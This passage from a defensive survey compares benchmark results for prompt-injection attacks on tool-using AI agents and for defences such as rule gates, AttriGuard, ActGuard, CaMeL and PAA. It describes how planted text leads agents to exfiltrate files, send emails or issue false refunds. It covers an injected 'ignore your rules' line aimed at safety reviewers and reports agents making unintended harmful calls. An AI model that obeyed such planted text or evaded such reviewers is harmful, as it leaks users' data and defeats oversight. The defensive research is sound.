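| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% (38.5%) | 6.6% (4.6%) | 20.2% (17.9%) |

Task Shield did better on three models and much worse on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither figure covers attackers who adapt to the check, and Protect AI's detector has done badly against such attackers.

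The attacks that got past Task Shield were also more likely to stay hidden. On Qwen3-235B, 65% of successful attacks were covert with no defence and 96% with Task Shield. The covert share rose on the other three models too. This may be because Task Shield allows the calls that look most like part of the user's task, and users may also be less likely to notice those calls.

Lee and colleagues tested Task Shield and the detector separately, so the results don't show how many attacks would get past both. On Qwen3-235B, the combined rate would be about 2.5% if the two defences failed independently. If every attack that got past Task Shield also got past the detector, the rate would stay at 11.2%. To measure the combined rate, researchers would need to record the results of both defences for the same attacks.

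### A public competition and the latest models

In a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against each model. Dziemian and colleagues probably described the same competition.

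That is about 19,000 attempts per model, so a single success against each is easy to reach. The differences between models are more informative. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models weren't consistently more or less vulnerable.

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of attacks from such competitions, and AI companies now report their results on it. The figures below give the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds. The Claude figures and the first GPT column come from Anthropic's Opus 5 results, as quoted by Schneier on Security. The last column comes from OpenAI.

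| Model | Anthropic's Opus 5 results | OpenAI's Astra results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

OpenAI's test used 1,810 selected attacks from early 2026 on coding, computer-use and other tool-using agents, and Astra had its safeguards on.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one set of results and 27.0% in the other, although the same firm ran both tests with the same number of attempts. The attacks or settings must have differed, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in the same set of results, while Astra's was a little under a third. This rough comparison suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better, but a direct test could give a different answer.

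OpenAI's internal tests show a larger gain. Resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so the failure rate fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell only to about a third. The two tests count failures differently, but the gap is also likely due to training, because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red that it also used for the internal tests, and a model should do best against the kind of attack it has trained on.

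Agents also make harmful tool calls without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 8.0% of tests and Astra in 3.0%, with a policy telling each model when to ask for the user's approval. So a company that finds an unauthorised email in its logs can't assume that someone planted an instruction.

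### Why the rates don't form a single ranking

Claude Opus 4.8's attack success rate depends heavily on the test and its settings. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests with thinking on and no added safeguards. The rate fell to 0.5% with safeguards on, and to zero with thinking also turned off.

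The unit of counting can change a result just as much. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario, meaning the share of scenarios with at least one successful attempt, depends on how the successes are distributed. It is 5% if all ten attempts succeeded in each of five scenarios, and 50% if one attempt succeeded in each of 50 scenarios.

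Studies that use the same benchmark may not run the same tests. AgentDojo had 629 cases in 2024, including 240 in its Workspace environment. The version Lee and colleagues used has 949, including 560 in Workspace. Workspace's weight in the overall average rose from 38% to 59%, so a model's overall rate could change between versions even if its rate in every environment stayed the same.

Companies also test different things when they test for prompt injection. In April 2026, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, according to VentureBeat. The result was a resistance score, where higher is better. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score too well for it to be useful. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when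 the user typed the attack (direct injection) and higher ones when it arrived through tools or outside content. A direct-injection figure is therefore of little use in judging the buyer's assistant.

To rank models fairly, every model must be tested with the same attacks, tools, number of attempts and safeguards. Gray Swan's results within one company's table come closest to this.

### Low rates on old attacks

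Even a fair ranking on a fixed set of attacks can be a poor guide to what an attacker who adapts could do. When CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the user tasks to develop new attacks for that model. The best one succeeded 81% of the time on the tasks they had held back for the final test.

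The competition results suggest why old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. CAISI found that attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. A fixed test set contains attacks found against earlier models, so most of them will fail against a more resistant new model, and the result will reveal little about attacks written for that model. This is consistent with the gap that Kurakin and colleagues found on Gemini models between old competition attacks and new automated ones.

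An attacker may not need to know the victim's tools to prepare such an attack. The attacks CAISI developed in the Workspace environment also worked in the Travel, Slack and Banking environments.

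## Checks and system designs that act on the tool call

However Supplier C words its web page, it can steal the buyer's contract only if the agent makes one tool call to open the file and another to send it. Several defences therefore act on the call. Fixed rules specify which tools, arguments and destinations an agent may use. Action reviewers judge whether the user's task explains a proposed call. Information-flow designs track where each piece of text came from and prevent untrusted text from determining what the agent does. Developers can run rules and reviewers at the checkpoints in commercial products, but an information-flow design usually requires them to build the agent differently.

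### Fixed rules for tools, arguments and destinations

A fixed rule is ordinary code that treats the same call in the same session the same way, however persuasive a web page is. Progent, which Narisetty and colleagues tested, enforces rules about which tool calls an agent may make. For the buyer's assistant, they might allow any search and any sum but restrict email to a few addresses.

Zhao and colleagues built a rule-based gate of this kind for OpenClaw, the agent in their LivePI tests. It works as follows:

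1. The harness pauses each proposed call and gives the gate the tool's name, the arguments and a record of the session.
2. The gate assigns the tool to a group, such as shell, network or files, and picks out any file paths, destinations and commands in the arguments.
3. Each rule that applies returns "allow", "review" or "block".
4. The gate takes the strictest answer.
5. The harness runs an allowed call, asks a person about a call marked for review, and refuses a blocked one.

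For a tool *t*, an argument *q* and a session record *h*, the decision is:

decision(*t*, *q*, *h*) = the strictest of *r*(*t*, *q*, *h*) over all rules *r*, where allow < review < block

Adding a rule can therefore make the gate stricter but never looser. Rules can also use the session record to take earlier calls into account. Once the agent has opened something sensitive, the gate sends any later call that could move data out for review. Another rule blocks all further calls once too many have been blocked, which limits an attacker who keeps trying.

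*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Progent with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn has longer tasks and includes legitimate third-party instructions that the agent has to follow.

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 67.0% | 36.6% | 33.9% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 60.8% | 47.8% | 5.2% |
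| AgentDyn | None | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 6.7% | 3.8% | 10.7% |

On AgentDojo, Progent stopped most attacks with a modest drop in completed tasks. On AgentDyn, it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 28 of 60 to four. Wang and colleagues think this is because restricting tools early blocks operations that a task needs later. They were comparing Progent with their own system. Progent's results also depend heavily on its rules, so a developer who writes rules for one familiar product might do much better. Wang and colleagues give no running cost for Progent, but checking a fixed rule doesn't require another call to a model.

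### OpenClaw with an input filter and a gate

Zhao and colleagues paired their gate with a filter on incoming text. They ran OpenClaw on a rented server with test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, a browser, a shell and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Their 169 cases combined a place where the attack arrived, a way of wording or hiding it, and one of five goals:

- find wallet files and email the findings to an outsider
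- switch off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download and run a script
- forward a summary of private email
- transfer cryptocurrency

A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers also checked for real effects such as sent emails and changed settings. Without the added defence, the attack success rates were:

| Where the attack arrived | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Kimi K2.5 |
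|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 12% | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 30% | 50% | 34% | 12% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 29.6% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 16.6% |

Group-chat attacks always worked, partly because OpenClaw passed every group member's messages to the model with the same "user" label as its owner's. A better model can't reliably fix this, because the label it receives is wrong. A gate on the tool call can still stop the resulting transfer or email.

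The filter looks for fixed patterns in incoming text, such as demands to ignore earlier instructions, claims of special authority, and hidden content. Zhao and colleagues added seven rules to the gate's built-in ones. The new rules cover wallet material, firewall settings, email, sensitive documents, credentials, sharing with outsiders, and system configuration.

With both layers on, the attack success rate on GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% (46 of 169) to zero. The defence was not tested with the other four models. In 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls, and the gate held eight for review and blocked one (1.00% in total).

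In the zero result, a call held for review counts as a stopped attack. If the gate had held all 46 of the earlier successes and the owner had wrongly approved one in ten, about 2.7% of attacks would still have succeeded. The seven rules also match the resources that the five goals target, so the result shows that rules can protect resources a developer has thought of, but not how the gate would handle a different goal.

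Zhao and colleagues report no results for either layer alone. They credit the seven added rules for the fall to zero, which suggests that the gate accounts for much of it, but the filter's contribution is unknown. They also don't report cost or how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. The 1.00% measures interruptions, and it would probably be higher in a job that used the protected resources more often. For example, one rule requires review when the agent reads, searches or sends email, which would make an email assistant tiresome to use.

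### AttriGuard's shadow run

A fixed rule can control whether an assistant may send email at all, but an action reviewer has to judge whether the user's task explains a particular email.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the wording of tool results caused a tool call. It generates the agent's next step twice, once with the real results and once with versions that keep the facts but sound less like instructions. If a call appears only with the real results, their wording probably caused it.

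They define the control effect of the tool results on a call *c* as:

CE(*c*) = log *P*(*c* | *H*) − log *P*(*c* | *H*₀)

Here *H* is the real history, and *H*₀ is the same history with neutral results, which can inform the model but not steer it. Suppose the model would email supplier C with probability 0.80 given the real page and 0.02 given the neutral one. The control effect is log(0.80/0.02), or about 3.7. If the probabilities of calling the calculator are 0.90 and 0.85, its control effect is only about 0.06.

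Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, and nobody can write a perfectly neutral version of a page. AttriGuard therefore uses an approximation at each step:

1. The agent's model proposes its next tool calls. If it proposes none, its answer goes to the user.
2. A second model rewrites the newest tool results. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into reports, so "you should send the report" becomes "the text states that the report should be sent". A stronger setting also weakens any reasons given for an action.
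3. AttriGuard builds a shadow history from the user's request, the agent's real past actions and the rewritten results.
4. The agent's model proposes its next calls again, this time from the shadow history.
5. AttriGuard compares each original call with the shadow calls. If none uses the same tool, it rejects the call. If one has the same tool and arguments, the harness runs the call. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's task.
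6. A rejected call returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent carries on.

The shadow history needs to contain the agent's real past actions. If the shadow run chose its own actions from the beginning, it might do things in a different order, and AttriGuard would wrongly flag the difference as an attack.

He et al. tested four fixed attacks on AgentDojo. They first removed 62 of the 944 attack cases, either because the attack needed no tool call or because the user had handed the decision to the outside text. The table gives averages over the four attacks, except for the time, which comes from only one.

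| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 67.4% | 52.3% | 0% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.8% | 47.7% | 15.5% | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 54.3% | 48.0% | 0% | 41.2 |

AttriGuard made each case take about three times as long. On Llama it also doubled the number of tokens the agent used, not counting the rewriting and judging. The gain on Gemini without an attack was only nine tasks out of 92, which is weak evidence that the check makes an agent more capable. AttriGuard is weaker on long tasks, such as AgentDojo's travel tasks. Llama completed roughly 20% fewer of these with AttriGuard, because the two runs often differed even when nothing was wrong.

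AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for checking. In a test by He and colleagues with GPT-4.1-mini, having the agent work from the rewritten text also stopped every attack, but the agent completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks instead of 70.6%, because the rewriting loses details that later calls need.

They then gave an automated attacker a description of the defence, information about which calls it had blocked, and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama. Under the same conditions on Gemini, it beat MELON in 82.0% of cases. MELON also runs the agent twice, but it hides the user's request in the second run.

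All ten attacks that succeeded against AttriGuard made the agent visit a certain website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more information for the visit to look like an implied sub-task. AttriGuard can't reliably reject a call that the agent might reasonably have made for the user anyway.

### ActGuard's search for the responsible text

AttriGuard rejects a suspicious call without finding the sentence that caused it. ActGuard looks for that sentence, removes it and lets the agent try again. At each step:

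1. The agent's model proposes a call and names one to three tools it expects to use after that. These form the forecast for the next step.
2. ActGuard checks whether the proposed tool was in the forecast from the previous step.
3. It splits all earlier tool results into passages of 80 to 180 characters and groups near-duplicates.
4. If the tool was not in the forecast, ActGuard finds the five passages most similar to the whole call and keeps any that made the unexpected tool more likely. If the tool was in the forecast, it finds the five passages most similar to the call's arguments.
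5. A verifier model reads the user's request, the proposed call, the earlier results and the selected passages with their neighbours. It marks any passage that contains an injection.
6. If it marks nothing, the harness runs the call. Otherwise ActGuard hides the marked passages, the agent proposes a new call, and the audit starts again. ActGuard allows two such repairs per call.

To test whether a passage *s* favoured the unexpected tool, ActGuard computes:

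Δ(*s*) = [log *P*(unexpected tool) − log *P*(unexpected tool without *s*)] − [log *P*(expected tool) − log *P*(expected tool without *s*)]

It divides each logarithm by the number of tokens in the tool's name, so that long names don't count against a tool. Suppose both names are one token long, and hiding supplier C's paragraph lowers the probability of the code interpreter from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of the calculator from 0.2 to 0.7. The first bracket is then about 1.79 and the second about −1.25, so Δ is about 3.04. Any passage with a score above zero goes to the verifier. The probabilities come from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, so they only stand in for those of the agent's own model.

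A tool outside the forecast only leads to a different search, because the forecast isn't a list of permitted tools. It would work poorly as one, since with GPT-4o-mini it included the agent's next tool only 65.9% of the time.

Removing the argument-based search raised attack success from 3.0% to 24.5% on one part of AgentDyn. The forecast cannot detect an attack that changes only the recipient of an expected email.

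Wang and colleagues report these results for the whole of AgentDyn:

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ActGuard | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 5.0% | 7.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ActGuard | 26.7% | 26.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 70.0% | 67.7% | 5.4% |
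| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ActGuard | 60.0% | 57.5% | 0% |

ActGuard greatly reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini without reducing the number of tasks it completed. DeepSeek resisted most attacks by itself. ActGuard stopped the remaining 5.4%, but the agent failed to complete about a tenth of all tasks as a result. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. The Gemini agent completed only three of 60 tasks without ActGuard, so its improvement is weak evidence of better security. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard reduced attack success from 33.9% to 0.4%.

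The choice of verifier affects usefulness more than security. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, 87.5% of the passages it marked were injections, compared with 69.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The agent also completed only half as many tasks under attack with GPT-4o-mini, because ActGuard hid text the agent needed.

ActGuard raised Wang and colleagues' measure of token cost by 26% and roughly doubled the time per task, from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds. They label these figures as DeepSeek's, but the success rates listed alongside match their GPT-4o-mini results, so it's unclear which model the figures are for.

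### CaMeL and a plan made before reading

AttriGuard and ActGuard let outside text reach the agent and then try to work out what it did. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes its plan without looking at any outside text. The plan takes the form of a program, and CaMeL tracks the data that passes through it. A design of this kind works as follows:

1. A model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a program that calls the tools in a certain order. It hasn't read a web page, file or email at this point.
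2. An interpreter runs the program. Tool results go into the program's variables and never return to the model that wrote it.
3. Each value carries a label with its sources and the people who may receive it.
4. When the program combines values, the result inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a set of rules, and it runs the call only if the rules allow it.

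For a value *y* that the program computes from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the labels combine like this:

sources(*y*) = sources(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(*x*ₙ)

readers(*y*) = readers(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*ₙ)

A summary of the contract and supplier C's page would therefore have two sources, and only someone allowed to read both could receive it. These labels resemble the capabilities Hardy wanted for his compiler, because both keep the permission attached to the thing it applies to.

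For the buyer's request, the program might be:

```
for supplier in [A, B, C]:
    page = search(supplier)
    price, delivery = read_numbers(page)
    total[supplier] = 40 * price + delivery
show(total)
```

The `read_numbers` step needs a model because prices can appear anywhere on a page, but that model has no tools and must return two numbers. Supplier C's paragraph may cause it to return the wrong price, but the paragraph can't add a line to the program. The program doesn't include the code interpreter or the mail sender, so the assistant never calls them.

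Labels have to cover choices as well as copied text. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. Both addresses come from the user, but the page's language determines which one the agent uses. In a program written in advance, that choice is a visible branch that the user asked for, and neither path can send anything to any other address.

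CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests, but it completed far fewer tasks. The AgentDojo figures come from He and colleagues, and the AgentDyn figures come from Wang and colleagues. Both groups were comparing CaMeL with their own systems.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 38.0% | 0% |
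| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 0% | 0% |

The agent did nothing useful on AgentDyn, so an attack success rate of zero there means little. AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to change what it does after reading something, which a plan made in advance can't easily allow for. Wang and colleagues found that complete plans from GPT-4o-mini matched the agent's later actions only 10.2% of the time without an attack, and never under attack.

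CaMeL was also slow, taking 165 seconds per case on AgentDojo with Gemini, compared with 11 for the undefended agent. It used more than ten times as many input tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this overhead to blocked code, which the model may have to repair several times.

CaMeL is therefore best suited to repetitive work whose steps a developer or model can predict, such as comparing three quotes. It is much less suited to a coding agent that has to read an error message before choosing its next step.

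### Recovering the flow from a running agent

AgentArmor tries to keep the agent's freedom to change course. It lets an ordinary agent run and analyses the trace, the record of its messages, calls and results, as if it were a program. Liu and colleagues describe the method as recovering which data and decisions each action depends on, then checking those dependencies against policies. Applied to the buyer's email, the analysis would go like this:

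1. Take the trace up to the proposed call.
2. Link each argument to the text that supplied it. The address leads back to supplier C's page, and the message body leads back to the contract and the budget.
3. Link the decision to send an email to whatever prompted it, which is again C's page.
4. Label each source by how far the buyer trusts it and how private it is, and carry the labels along the links.
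5. Refuse the call if the labels at the end break a policy, for example one against sending private data to an address from an untrusted source.

Program analysts call this last step type-checking. A compiler does something similar when it rejects a program that divides a number by a word.

CaMeL's interpreter can track where a value came from because it moved the value itself. AgentArmor has to infer the links between what the model read and what it did from the trace, which is difficult because a language model can paraphrase a sentence or act on something it read twenty steps earlier without mentioning it. AgentArmor could let an attack through if it misses a link, or block legitimate work if it infers a false one.

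None of the three comparisons by He, Wang, Liu and their colleagues includes AgentArmor, but Liu and colleagues tested a related design, ARGUS. It builds a graph of influences from the trace and allows an action only if trusted sources support it and it stays within the task's limits.

### Attacks spread over several steps

In many tests, the planted text asks directly for the harmful action. Liu and colleagues studied attacks in which the text affects several ordinary-looking steps before the harm occurs, while the agent continues its task. In one, a payment record contained a false note that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order and amount against genuine records, then issued another refund of $3,612.59.

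The study paired each of the 479 confirmed attacks on Claude Code and Codex with a clean run of the same task. About 13% of the attacks needed two steps, half needed three, and the rest needed four or more. The runs yielded 3,112 actions that did more than read, of which 1,140 were labelled as advancing the attack. Each reviewer received the history up to an action and had to pass or block that action.

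They also built their own reviewer, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA). It splits an action into parts, such as the operation, recipient and amount, and checks what supplied each value and what led the agent to choose it. Copying an amount from a record is ordinary use, but if the agent pays again because of a claim in the record, the record may have had no authority to prompt that decision. PAA blocks an action if two conditions hold. A source that an attacker could have altered must have had a substantial effect that the task doesn't justify, and that source must either have steered the decision without authority or conflict with other evidence.

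| Reviewer | Attack steps caught, Claude Code | Other actions blocked, Claude Code | Attack steps caught, Codex | Other actions blocked, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| ARGUS | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| VIGIL | 17.4% | 14.1% | 30.7% | 22.6% |
| AgentDoG | 40.1% | 40.9% | 31.9% | 27.2% |

PAA, ARGUS and VIGIL all ran on Claude Sonnet 5, while AgentDoG used its own small model. ARGUS and VIGIL can't judge an agent's final message, so Liu and colleagues counted those messages as passed. On tool calls alone, ARGUS caught 75.4% of attack steps on Claude Code and 77.8% on Codex, but it also blocked 48.1% and 20.0% of the other calls, respectively. PAA blocked about 7% of the other calls on both agents.

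Even PAA's accuracy depends on the model it uses. With GPT-5.5, it caught only 67.9% of the attack steps on Codex and blocked 14.0% of the other actions. Code review was particularly hard, and PAA caught between 33% and 78% of attack steps there across the four combinations of agent and reviewing model. It often misjudged how much a change mattered, or failed to connect a final message to a report that the attack had already corrupted.

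A reviewer has several chances to block an attack that takes several steps. When Liu and colleagues replayed the attacked runs using Sonnet 5's decisions, the first action PAA blocked was an attack step in 87.5% of runs on Claude Code and 88.7% on Codex. They didn't test what the agent would have done after the block. PAA interrupted a legitimate action in 5% to 7% of the clean runs that changed or sent something. It also withheld a finished result in 8% to 14% of all clean runs.

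These results don't cover AttriGuard or ActGuard. The false refund note could be difficult for AttriGuard because the note works by making a claim, without giving an order. If the note were rewritten as "the record states that the refund was returned", it would still give the agent a reason to pay.

### Three rules for the buyer's assistant

The buyer's request shows where the three approaches differ. Each column applies a single rule with no other defence.

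| | Fixed rule | Action reviewer | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Email only addresses that the buyer typed | Run a call only if it survives AttriGuard's shadow run | Web pages may supply prices but may not choose a tool, file or recipient |
| What it blocks | The email to supplier C | The program that opens the session's files | The program and the email |
| Legitimate work it may block | An order to an address on supplier B's page | A useful call that the shadow run leaves for later | Adding tax because supplier B's page says to |
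| What passes | The program, including one that deletes the budget | A false surcharge stated as a fact | A false price on supplier C's own page |

The fixed rule is the simplest to build, and it also stops supplier C from having its quotes desk copied on an email to a colleague. But it covers only email, so the developer needs a separate rule for an interpreter with network access.

In the shadow run, supplier C's paragraph becomes a statement that totals are verified by running a program over the session's files. The model would probably move on to the calculator, so AttriGuard would reject the program. The 5% "handling adjustment" is harder to catch. If the page says that competitors' prices exclude a 5% handling charge, the shadow run may well include the same charge, and AttriGuard would then allow the calculation.

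The information-flow rule stops that surcharge because the plan only multiplies each price by forty. This also means the plan leaves out supplier B's legitimate 20% tax. The buyer could fix this by asking for totals including tax. The plan would then read a tax rate from each page and apply it only to that supplier's price, so supplier C still couldn't change its competitors' totals.

### Reviewers that read the attacker's text

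A reviewer that runs on a language model is vulnerable to the same attack as the agent. ActGuard's verifier and the model that rewrites tool results for AttriGuard both read the planted text.

Both research teams tested whether planted text could manipulate the defense itself. Wang et al. added a sentence telling any safety auditor to ignore its rules and declare the text harmless. Attack success didn't rise with any of the three verifiers they tried. This is mildly reassuring, but a real attacker could try many other sentences. AttriGuard faced a harder test because the automated attacker could revise its text after each failure. Some of that text demanded that nobody modify it during processing, and none of those attempts worked. He et al. credit their decision to limit the information each part of the system receives. The judge, for example, receives the user's task, the proposed call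 and the shadow calls, but not the page.

Liu and colleagues excluded attacks on the reviewer from their study. PAA's code confirms that each passage the model quotes exists, which stops the model from blocking an action based on invented evidence. The model still judges whether the passage justifies the action.

The AI Now Institute's July 2026 demonstration shows that automatic approval of commands can fail. A developer can limit the damage by letting a reviewer tighten the fixed rules but never loosen them, as in Zhao and colleagues' gate. An attacker who fools the reviewer still can't send an email that the rules forbid.

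### Rules that fall out of date

Zhao and colleagues wrote seven custom rules to protect a wallet, a firewall and a mailbox, because their test server had all three. If the owner later connects a payroll service, there will be no custom rule for it. Hardy rejected a list of protected files for the same reason.

A developer can choose whether the gate allows or refuses a tool call that no rule covers. If it allows the call, any tool the developer forgot is open to attack. If it refuses, the forgotten tool doesn't work, and somebody will soon notice and write the missing rule. Refusing by default is safer for tools that send, pay or delete, but it's irritating for tools that only read public pages.

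Reviewers reduce this work because they judge each call against the user's request, but they also need upkeep. He et al. warn that updating the model that does AttriGuard's rewriting could change how well the defence works.

### Approval by habit

Several of these systems depend on asking a person to decide the hardest cases, but Adam and colleagues pointed out that people tire of such requests. The OpenClaw gate sends doubtful calls to its owner, and He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm calls that AttriGuard would otherwise reject by mistake.

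False alarms make this worse. Suppose one action in 1,000 advances an attack, and a reviewer performs as well as PAA did on Claude Code, catching 86% of attack steps and stopping 6% of other actions. In 1,000 actions, it would ask the user about roughly 60 legitimate ones, which works out to about 70 false alarms for every attack step it caught. A user who has approved 70 harmless requests in a row is likely to approve the next one without reading it.

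Fewer approval requests would help. The OpenClaw gate requested approval for eight calls in 123 tasks, about one task in 15, and its owner could plausibly read each request. A developer can get closer to that rate by requesting approval only for calls that are hard to undo.

The wording of the approval request also matters. "Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives the buyer no reason to refuse. If the harness records where text came from, the request could instead read "Send text from your current supplier's contract to an address found on supplier C's page?" The buyer could answer that correctly in a few seconds without understanding any code.

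### Following provenance through a program

CaMeL's labels work because its interpreter carries out each step of the plan. Once an agent passes several files to an ordinary Python program, the harness no longer knows which of them affected which part of the output. The cautious answer is to label the whole output with everything the program could have read:

sources(output) = sources(program text) ∪ sources(every input the program can reach)

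If the interpreter can reach the contract, even a correct total for forty chairs counts as private, and the assistant can't email it to anyone outside the company. If the interpreter has also read supplier C's page, the total counts as untrusted.

Labels that spread this far soon become useless, because agents use text from sources an attacker could reach for almost everything they do. Liu and colleagues calculated that a reviewer that blocked every action influenced by such text would have blocked between 84% and 100% of the legitimate actions in their tests.

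Here too, the most practical remedy is to run the code in a fresh sandbox that receives only the inputs it needs. If the sandbox holds six numbers and no files, the output can depend only on the program and those numbers, so the label stays accurate without anyone analysing the code. Labelling is even easier with the arithmetic parser, because the harness can carry labels through each addition and multiplication.

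This doesn't work for a coding agent, which needs the whole project to do its job. In the OpenClaw tests, a malicious package ran as soon as the agent imported it, so the gate could inspect only the command that started the program. He et al. expect AttriGuard to have more trouble with code, where the same lines can hold both the information the agent needs and the instruction that misleads it. For these agents, the developer has to limit what the program can reach while it runs and what can leave the sandbox afterwards.
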